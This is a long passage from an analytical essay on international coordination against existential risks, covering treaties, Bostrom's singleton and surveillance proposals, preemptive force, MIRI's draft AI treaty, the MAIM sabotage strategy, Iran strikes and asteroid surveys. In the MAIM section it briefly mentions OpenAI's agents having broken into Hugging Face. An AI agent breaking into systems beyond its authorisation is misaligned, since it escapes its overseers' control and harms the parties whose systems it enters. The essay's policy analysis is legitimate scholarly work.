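Restraint on AI resembles a weakest-link good in that a single reckless developer could undo everyone else's caution, but it fits better under "mutual restraint", which Barrett covers in a separate chapter. A country that restrains its AI companies may be tempted to cheat precisely because its rivals are restraining theirs, whereas a country that eliminates smallpox at home has no reason to bring it back while its neighbours are eliminating it too. If all the countries think racing is very dangerous, the problem becomes more like smallpox, in which each is willing to act if it can trust the others.

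A treaty restraining AI would need the cooperation of far fewer countries than eradicating a disease does, since very few can currently train the most capable models. Safety research is closer to a best-effort good, because any developer can use a method that one laboratory publishes.

States also cooperate more easily if they know where the danger starts. Barrett (2013) found that a treaty can easily coordinate states when the threshold for a catastrophe is certain and avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than what they must give up. Suppose ten states must each give up one unit of a dangerous activity, losing 3, or suffer a catastrophe in which each loses 100. A state that cheats saves 3 and loses 100, so none of them cheats.

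Now suppose that the total the states must give up is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 50 units. If one state gives up one unit less, the chance of catastrophe rises by two percentage points. That state saves 3 and loses 2 on average, so it gains by cheating, even though the ten states together lose 20 on average.

Restraint on AI is one of the harder cases because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could cause an existential disaster. Research that located this threshold more precisely would make a treaty easier to agree on, even if it did not make the systems safer.

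### Ozone and biological weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the usual example of a global treaty that worked. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. In a note to his 2019 essay, Bostrom counts it as a success and says that efforts against global warming give much less reason for confidence.

The negotiators let the treaty take effect once 11 states that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so no single small country could hold up the rest. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with outsiders, which made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. A fund later helped developing countries pay for the change, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

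Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states generally struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but find it relatively easy to coordinate. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made protecting the ozone layer more of a coordination problem, because once most of a country's trading partners had joined, it was better off joining too. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases gave outsiders little reason to join and members little reason to comply. When *Resources* reviewed the Kyoto Protocol, Canada was more than 30% over its limit but still a member in good standing.

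Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. They detected the rise using measuring stations far from any factory. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a simpler rule but a much worse record. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining, and Western governments learned its size mainly from defectors. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added inspections. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would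 not catch cheats and might expose commercial secrets.

That objection had some merit, because a factory can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon with much the same equipment, and a small illegal stock leaves no trace in the atmosphere. The convention has probably strengthened the taboo against these weapons, but a taboo gives little protection against a government willing to break it in secret.

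AI has something in common with both cases. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips that few companies can make, so inspectors would have something to find and count. But a finished model is a file, and anyone who steals it can easily copy it.

### The singleton

Bostrom also looked for a more general solution than negotiating a treaty for each danger. In the appendix to the 2002 paper, he introduced the idea of a singleton, a world with only one independent agent at its highest level of organisation, while discussing very long-term competition between societies. Those that spend part of their wealth on unproductive activities they value, such as play, may lose out to those that spend everything on growth. A society that protects its "hobbyists" from this pressure will fall behind unless all the others do the same.

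In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton more fully as something that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligence would qualify. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another might also qualify, if it spread until everyone had a reason to adopt it.

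These arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems. A singleton has no rival to race against, and no one outside it can refuse to cooperate. It could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is suggestive, but many of those larger units grew by competing with their neighbours, and a world government would have no neighbours to compete with. He also noted that surveillance might help a singleton to form, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish.

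### The vulnerable world

The 2019 essay makes a conditional argument for coordination. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". There, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

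Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anybody can cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Cities would not survive for long. The materials for real nuclear weapons are very hard to make, but physicists did not know this before they investigated, so he concludes that humanity was lucky.

He considers four routes to stability:

1. Restrict technological development, which he recommends only for especially dangerous lines of work.
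2. Change people's motives. Since one malicious person might be enough, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, so that states can stop individuals and small groups before they act.
4. Establish global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have good reasons not to.

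Bostrom expects most from policing and governance, which deal with different dangers. If one person could release a plague that killed billions, every state would have to police its own population, and someone would have to compel the states that refused. Watching citizens more closely does not help against a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. He groups a race to superintelligence with the first-strike weapon because both dangers come from the incentives that rivals face.

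To show what extreme policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately ominous name. The tag's cameras and microphones send everything to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

Imprisoning innocent people is a greater difficulty than money. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, or more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. He suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the police caught 8,000 plotters at that rate, they would also imprison 800,000 innocent people.

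Bostrom worries that governments cannot wait until the need for such a system is obvious, because building it would take many years and a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since the next government could also use the system.

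### A government that nobody could remove

Bostrom had listed that danger himself in 2002. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world, then use surveillance or mind control to protect its government from rebellion. If it permanently stopped technological progress, the result would be a "crunch". An intolerant government that allowed progress but permitted only a narrow range of good lives would produce a "shriek".

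The same paper still recommends surveillance, though in a footnote Bostrom proposes that citizens also be able to watch the agencies that watch them. This would be a valuable protection in a democracy, but a government with no rivals and full control of the cameras could end it at any time.

Bostrom says that a singleton would put all the eggs in one basket. Under a bad national government, people can emigrate or take inspiration from freer countries, the economy may fall behind, and other states may intervene. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because the whole world would have one government.

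A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on this danger. Suppose that a divided world has a 20% chance of existential disaster this century, and a world government would reduce the chance to 5%. If q is the chance that the government becomes a permanent tyranny, it improves the odds only when

0.95 × (1 − q) > 0.80

This holds if q is below about 16%. People who think power almost always corrupts will put q well above that, so by their estimate a world government would not be worth having even if it did its job.

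Critics of the 2019 essay argue that it confuses the power to solve a problem with the will to do so. Many states could already tax pollution within their own borders, yet they subsidise fossil fuels instead. A world government would also have interest groups, and could spread the cost of favours to them over billions of people. It would have strong reasons to develop some of the most dangerous technologies itself, because it would want powerful AI for surveillance and might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebellion.

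These objections are strong against any assumption that a world government would be benevolent, but weaker against Bostrom's conclusion that the hypothesis gives one reason among several for stronger policing and governance. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages because he considers them well known, and he offers no overall verdict. The powers he wants are also narrow in principle. Police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority condemns, and the global institution would need to settle only disputes that threaten civilisation.

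The main difficulty is keeping those powers narrow. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could require several independent parties to consent before it revealed anything. This might stop a corrupt official, but not a government that appointed all the parties. He also observes that a single superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy the hypothesis, though few other countries would regard that as a framework for international action.

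Bostrom advises starting with partial measures, such as strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and tracking dangerous laboratory materials. These measures would protect against fewer disasters, but would also do less damage if the people running them proved untrustworthy.

### What exists for AI

International work on AI has so far concentrated on sharing evidence and holding talks. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads about a hundred experts who review what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. They published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and they leave policy recommendations to governments.

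In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss that evidence. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, announced their own dialogue in September 2026.

None of these arrangements obliges a government or a company to limit an AI system, but they may make a binding agreement more likely. Scientists had to establish that certain chemicals were destroying ozone before governments would restrict them, and a trusted scientific panel could narrow the uncertainty about when AI becomes dangerous. Even then, a government could accept all the panel's findings without acting on them.

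The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the most dangerous AI development until it could proceed safely, but people could keep using existing applications.

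The draft sets its limits by the number of calculations used in training. Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they could train only under supervision. To enforce these limits, the coalition would track AI chips, and owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and let inspectors monitor its use.

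These numbers fit together fairly well. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would therefore need

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

or about five years, to reach the forbidden level. They could reach the supervised level in about 18 days, so an unregistered cluster could break the lower limit but would be a very slow way to break the upper one. Somebody who hid a hundred such clusters and got them to work together could do it in less than three weeks, which is why the treaty would have to track the chips themselves.

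Better algorithms are a more serious difficulty. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, then within about four years a developer could do with 10²² operations what now takes 10²⁴. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors can find a data centre by its power supply and cooling, but they would have much more trouble finding a few mathematicians working on better algorithms, a problem the treaty would share with the Biological Weapons Convention.

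Like the Montreal Protocol, the draft agreement could encourage countries to join by restricting trade with outsiders, in this case by having members refuse to sell them advanced chips. This would work well while a few allied countries controlled the supply, but less well once an outsider could make its own chips. The draft doesn't have to wait for 193 countries to sign, but holdouts would still be a problem because the United States and China could each block the agreement, and each would know it.

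The draft is not binding because no government has adopted it. When they published it, its drafters acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

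## Last-resort preemptive action against states developing dangerous technologies

A treaty can fail if a single government refuses to sign it, so Bostrom's third recommendation was to be ready to use force as a last resort. He wanted people to consider in advance whether this would be morally justified, because democracies find it hard to act before the public has seen a danger, and the first demonstration of an existential danger might kill everyone.

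### The assembler scenario

Bostrom argues from a hypothetical case. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler. Scientists can already predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them, and designs for the replicators may be on the internet. Other laboratories can read most of the research in the open literature and will soon have assemblers of their own. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

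1. The technology will spread to "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths.
2. Sooner or later one of them will release a replicator and destroy the biosphere.
3. The only way to prevent this is to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence is in place.
4. Every country that could build an assembler must therefore accept temporary, monitored limits on its use.
5. Most countries will accept the limits willingly, and others will accept them under pressure. If a country still refuses after all persuasion has failed, only force or the threat of force remains.
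6. The need to prevent human extinction overrides the normal duty to respect a country's sovereignty.

Bostrom says the coalition should use only as much force as it needs to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He adds that it might compensate the people of the country it attacks, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did.

If all six steps are true, the conclusion is hard to reject. The people of the target country would die with everyone else if somebody released the replicators, so even they might be better off for the attack. But Bostrom stipulates the first three steps, and a real government could only estimate how fast the technology would spread and how soon a defence might arrive.

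In the fifth step, the least force that would work could be a full-scale war. An assembler laboratory might be too inconspicuous for an air force to find and bomb, so the coalition might have to invade and occupy an unwilling country to monitor its assemblers.

Bostrom also claims that a state's decision to press ahead without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression". In his view, it endangers the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. Simple arithmetic supports this comparison. If each missile killed 100,000 people on average, which is probably too many because most would land in the sea, five would kill 500,000. The world had about six billion people in 2002, so a one in 10,000 chance of killing everybody equals 600,000 expected deaths.

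The comparison shows that such a programme could be appallingly reckless even if it would probably do no harm. It doesn't show that it is too late for persuasion, because a government can stop a research programme at any time before it succeeds, whereas nobody can call back a missile in flight.

### Preemptive or preventive?

Bostrom calls his proposal preemptive, but international lawyers would call much of it preventive. In their usage, a preemptive attack stops an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack removes a threat that might arise later. Many lawyers accept preemptive attacks as self-defence, but very few accept preventive ones.

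The usual test for preemptive self-defence comes from an incident in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

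Bostrom's limits on force satisfy Webster's second condition fairly well. His proposal almost necessarily fails the first, because he permits an attack only after every attempt at persuasion, which takes a good deal of deliberation. The proposal also fits poorly with the United Nations Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and otherwise leaves the use of force to the Security Council. The Council can authorise an attack on a state that threatens the peace, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto it. A legal attack on any of them is therefore practically impossible, and they include the countries most likely to develop a dangerous technology first.

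Bostrom would not have found this decisive. He writes that respect for sovereignty is no excuse for failing to take countermeasures against a major existential risk. There is also a serious argument against reading the *Caroline* test literally. Suppose a replicator would destroy the biosphere within two days of its release, but the last chance to stop the technology spreading came a year earlier. A rule that forbids force until the danger is two days away would permit force only when it was useless. Some lawyers therefore ask whether a state is facing its last chance to defend itself, however far off the attack may be.

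This reading fits Bostrom's scenario, but any government can use it. A state that fears its neighbour's research can nearly always claim that next year will be too late, and the neighbour can claim the same about the state threatening it. Outsiders can't check a prediction about where a laboratory's work will lead, whereas under the *Caroline* test, crude as it is, they can at least check whether an army is massing on a border.

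Émile Torres co-wrote the history that dates existential risk research from Bostrom's paper, but has since become one of the fiercest critics of Bostrom's outlook. Torres argues that people who believe the future could contain an astronomical number of happy lives can justify almost any atrocity that makes that future slightly more likely.

The assembler scenario threatens nearly everyone alive with probable death, so the case for preemption there doesn't depend on counting future lives. Torres's objection is much stronger when the danger is uncertain. Suppose a preventive war would kill a million people. If the attacker counts only the eight billion people now alive, the war saves lives on average when it removes more than a one in 8,000 chance of extinction. If the attacker also counts a hundred future generations of the same size, the threshold drops to about one in 800,000. Almost any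 intelligence report would meet that standard, so a government that reasoned this way could go to war on very weak evidence.

### False alarms

Intelligence services would have to decide which programmes could really cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 5% of suspected programmes could, and that the services correctly flag 90% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected programmes, the results would be:

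| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not catastrophic | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged programmes, about 32%, are dangerous. Even with intelligence services that were 90% accurate, a coalition that attacked every flagged programme would hit 95 harmless ones and miss five dangerous ones.

If a second, independent source of equal accuracy also flagged a programme, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to about 81%. But intelligence sources are often less independent than they look. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, much of the American case that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories came from several reports that repeated the claims of a single defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had made the story up.

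False alarms alone do not refute Bostrom. A 32% chance that a programme will kill everyone is intolerable, and he could accept some mistaken attacks to avoid it. He also needs the attacks to work, though, and they must not cause a disaster of their own. Let p be the chance that a flagged programme is catastrophic, e the share of the danger that an attack removes and q the chance that the attack itself leads to an existential disaster, such as an all-out nuclear war. The attack makes humanity safer only if

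p × e > q

With p at 32%, an attack that removes half the danger is worthwhile if q is below 16%. If it removes only a tenth, q must be below 3.2%. q may be close to zero for an attack on a small, isolated country, but could easily be too high for one on a nuclear power. If attacks tend to make the target more determined, they could increase the danger, making e negative, and no attack would be safe enough. The history of strikes on nuclear programmes gives some idea of how large e is.

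### What strikes have achieved

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. It was the third attack on the project in little more than two years. Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that Israeli saboteurs had damaged the reactor's core in a French port in 1979, and that Iranian jets had hit the site in 1980 but done little damage. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb, and claimed that the strike had set Iraq back by at least ten years.

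Many people, including Bill Clinton, came to regard the raid as a success. Reiter doubted this in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, partly because the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium. International inspectors were also monitoring the reactor, and France had promised to shut it down if Iraq tried to misuse it.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, went further, using new Iraqi sources that included interviews with scientists from the programme. She found that before the raid Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, only a disorganised effort that might have led to one. An Arms Control Association summary describes that effort as in a state of "drift". After the raid, Saddam Hussein secretly set up a weapons programme, spent heavily on it during the war with Iran, and told his scientists to try several ways of enriching uranium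 at once. The raid forced them onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but by 1991, when the Gulf War interrupted the work, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

*The Begin Doctrine*, published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, takes the opposite view. It counts the attacks on Osirak and, in 2007, on a Syrian reactor as lasting successes, because later events delayed both programmes for much longer than rebuilding would have taken. The delays were real, but the raids were not solely responsible for them. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors found and dismantled the secret programme after Saddam had invaded Kuwait for unrelated reasons and lost the war that followed. Syria fell into civil war four years after its reactor was bombed.

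The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every known attack on a nuclear programme since 1941. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they found only two in peacetime, both by Israel. Their analysis of 16 attacks suggests that the peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. The wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were.

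In the same research, the attacks that worked came well before the target was close to having a bomb. They are also the hardest to justify legally under the *Caroline* test, because there was no imminent threat.

The stage of a programme also matters because it affects whether a country rebuilds after an attack, as Braut-Hegghammer explains in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, but one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, has more invested in it, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She expects attacks on such a country to increase the risk. Attacks may also drive the work underground and give other countries a false sense of security.

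This counts heavily against Bostrom's scenario. His target is a country that has access to most of the necessary research and may already have the replicator designs. That is close to the worst stage at which to attack, because bombs can destroy equipment but not scientists' knowledge.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq went beyond a strike and removed the government. It began a year after Bostrom's paper appeared, and American officials made a similar case against waiting, warning that the first proof of an Iraqi nuclear weapon might be a mushroom cloud. The war would not have met Bostrom's conditions, since nothing Iraq was accused of having could have ended humanity, but it still shows how governments can misapply such arguments. Inspectors found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles like those the United States had described, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 civilians.

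In an opinion piece about Iran, Braut-Hegghammer wrote that after a strike, an attacker has to choose between more strikes, containment and regime change. All three had gone badly in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. She thought the world might have to learn to live with a nuclear Iran.

Leaving a dangerous programme alone has occasionally turned out better than people feared. President Kennedy worried that a Communist China would behave more aggressively once it had the bomb, and the United States considered attacking the Chinese programme but decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war. A strike could have started a major war over a threat that deterrence has contained for more than sixty years, though that record doesn't prove the risk was small.

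### Iran since June 2025

Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that bombing Iran might not work because its facilities were spread out, some might be secret, and its own scientists could rebuild what an attacker destroyed. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, since Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they fired missiles at each other's territory.

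Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one, near Isfahan. On 12 June, Iran had declared that plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

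The agency also lost track of the uranium. It last estimated, for June 2025, that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons and enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported in February that inspectors could not tell how much remained, what form it was in or where Iran kept it. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan but could not show what the vehicles carried.

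A second war began on 28 February 2026, partly to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Three months later, Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes* reported no major changes in the agency's overall assessment. Before June 2025, inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day. By November 2026, they had access only to the Bushehr power station, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

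None of this means that Iran is building a bomb. Iran says its programme is peaceful, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence that anyone has diverted the uranium. The bombing clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich more uranium, but inspectors can no longer see the evidence they need to judge whether it made an Iranian bomb less likely.

Losing inspectors after a first strike also makes false alarms more likely, which can leave the attacker with much weaker grounds for a second. Suppose that without inspectors, intelligence services detect only 70% of dangerous programmes and wrongly flag 30% of the others. If 5% of all programmes are dangerous, as before, a flagged programme has only an 11% chance of being dangerous, down from 32% with inspectors.

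### Airstrikes on data centres

Yudkowsky brought the argument for force into the AI debate in *Time* magazine in March 2023. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, called for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wanted the others to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

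Many readers took Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal as a call for violence. He replied that he meant states enforcing an international agreement, and that he opposed attacks by individuals. The distinction is sound, because all serious laws ultimately rest on force, and a state that knew the agreement's limit could avoid an airstrike by staying below it.

Yudkowsky proposes the same sequence as Bostrom, with an agreement first, then pressure, then force against a holdout. But his condition for using force is much easier to check. The coalition has to judge only whether a cluster is too big, whereas in the assembler scenario it has to judge whether a country's research will lead to catastrophe. His rule should therefore lead to fewer factual mistakes. The drawback is that the coalition might bomb a cluster that would never have hurt anyone.

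The earlier inequality shows why people disagree so sharply about his proposal. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone might set p at 95%. If a strike would halve the danger, they should accept up to a 47.5% risk of an equally bad war. Someone who sets p at 2% should accept a risk of at most 1%, and an attack on a nuclear power might well carry a higher risk than that. They disagree mostly about how dangerous AI is, and neither has to be unusually willing or unwilling to go to war to reach their conclusion.

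### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published a strategy that, unlike Yudkowsky's proposal, does not need a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which neither superpower dared to launch its missiles because the other could still destroy it in return.

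Under MAIM, states deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the system to gain a decisive military advantage, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either risk would give the state good reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects such sabotage, none has much to gain from seeking dominance. The possible responses range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a last resort.

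In Bostrom's plan, a coalition of responsible states would use force against an irresponsible one, whereas MAIM is symmetrical. An American project that went too far would be as much a target as a Chinese one, so no state has to trust another's claim to be responsible.

*Against racing to AGI* (July 2025) finds some value in mutual deterrence because it slows both sides down, whereas a race pushes each to go faster. But the paper warns that sabotage could become harder, since companies and governments have strong reasons to protect their projects from cyberattack, and AI may help them do it. If covert sabotage stopped working, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

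MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, and a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must notice when the rival is close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the strategy's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford is also sceptical of the scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

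Even with good intelligence, the two sides would need a shared understanding of what counts as going too far. A government might consider an attack on a data centre limited sabotage, while the country attacked might see it as the start of a war. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines on AI, or how a state would react to an attack on its data centres. It also asks whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in a war if the armed forces relied on their systems.

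Small yearly risks of misunderstanding would add up. If there is a 5% chance each year that one side mistakes an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attacks it, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A government could also mistake an accident for sabotage, as might have happened if OpenAI's agents had broken into a rival country's laboratory during a crisis instead of into Hugging Face.

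In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that any superpower would act to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. In their view, states will be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into a system of deterrence.

Some historical evidence supports their premise. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not stop states from attacking nuclear programmes. States would accept severe consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb was a serious threat. But the peacetime raids hit Iraq and Syria, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Attacking a data centre in the United States or China would be far riskier.

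The reply is most convincing as an argument for preparation. If states are going to be suspicious anyway, it helps to agree on red lines, keep crisis hotlines open and let inspectors see enough to prevent panic. These measures don't require anyone to threaten sabotage, and they are most of what a treaty would need, so governments could adopt them without deciding whether they believe in MAIM.

### What an attacker can find

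Unlike Bostrom's assembler laboratory, the largest AI projects are enormous, so an attacker would at least know where to strike. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, a September 2026 list by the research group Epoch AI, puts the biggest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, so an attacker who has located a data centre still can't tell by satellite which it is doing. Finding out would take spies, intercepted communications or inspectors.

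The products are also much easier to move than the buildings:

| | What an attacker could find | What could survive a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Assembler laboratory, as Bostrom imagined it | Perhaps nothing | Designs, published research and hidden assemblers |
| Uranium enrichment | Large plants, unless they are underground | Enriched uranium and trained scientists |
| Frontier AI | Data centres and their power supply | Copies of models, algorithms and trained researchers |

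Iran's missing uranium weighs less than half a tonne, so a single lorry could carry it. A trained AI model is even easier to save, because its owner can copy the file to another country before an attack. Copies need chips to run, so destroying data centres would limit how many could run at once, but it would not eliminate the model.

An attacker would have to strike before training finished to prevent a dangerous model from existing. Nobody could have tested the finished model by then, and even its developers might not know what it would be able to do.

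## Programmes against specific risks: asteroid surveys, pandemic measures and advance review of experiments

Bostrom's fifth recommendation was to support programmes against asteroids, epidemics and hazardous physics experiments. Of his six recommendations, it has the most measurable results.

### Finding the asteroids

The asteroid search that Bostrom backed had already begun. In 1998 NASA had accepted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. Bostrom thought that was about the smallest size that could cause human extinction, though he considered a minimum of 3 to 10 km more likely. In 2005 Congress extended the goal to 90% of those over 140 metres, with a deadline of 2020.

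NASA reached the first goal late and missed the second by a long way. Astronomers knew of about a thousand near-Earth asteroids at the start of the century and more than 42,000 by September 2026, according to Fraza's *Біля Землі виявили понад 40 тисяч астероїдів*. The table combines that article's European Space Agency figures with counts and estimates from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* and Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026).

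| Width | Estimated number | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 934 | 94% |
| Over 140 m | 25,000 | 40% to 47% |
| 100 to 300 m | Not given | About 30% |

Bostrom estimated that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, which is a chance of one in 5,000 per century. None of the asteroids that size found so far has a significant chance of hitting us in the next hundred years. If the 6% not yet found are as likely to hit us as the average asteroid that size, the chance of an impact this century falls to about one in 86,000. The chance of extinction is lower still, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to find. Comets are harder to rule out, since they often arrive from the outer solar system with very little warning.

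The survey reduced the risk in Bostrom's subjective sense by ruling out most of the ways an impact could happen, without changing any asteroid's path. If astronomers had found an asteroid on course to hit Earth, the survey would have given governments time to respond.

In September 2022, NASA tested a way to deflect asteroids by crashing its half-tonne DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbit by 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

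DART's push changed the asteroid's speed by less than three millimetres per second, which adds up to about 850 km over ten years, or perhaps a few times that once orbital effects are included. The Earth is nearly 13,000 km across, so a push like this has to come many years before the impact. An asteroid ten times as wide would weigh about a thousand times as much, and Actualno quotes the astronomer David Jewitt as saying that it would take 1,000 probes like DART to shift it by the same amount. For an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity, Bostrom's suggestion of a rocket with a nuclear bomb still looks more practical.

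Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, says that no asteroid deflection system is ready, Exame reports. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If astronomers can expect decades of warning about large asteroids, that danger is a reason to wait until they find a target before building a deflection system.

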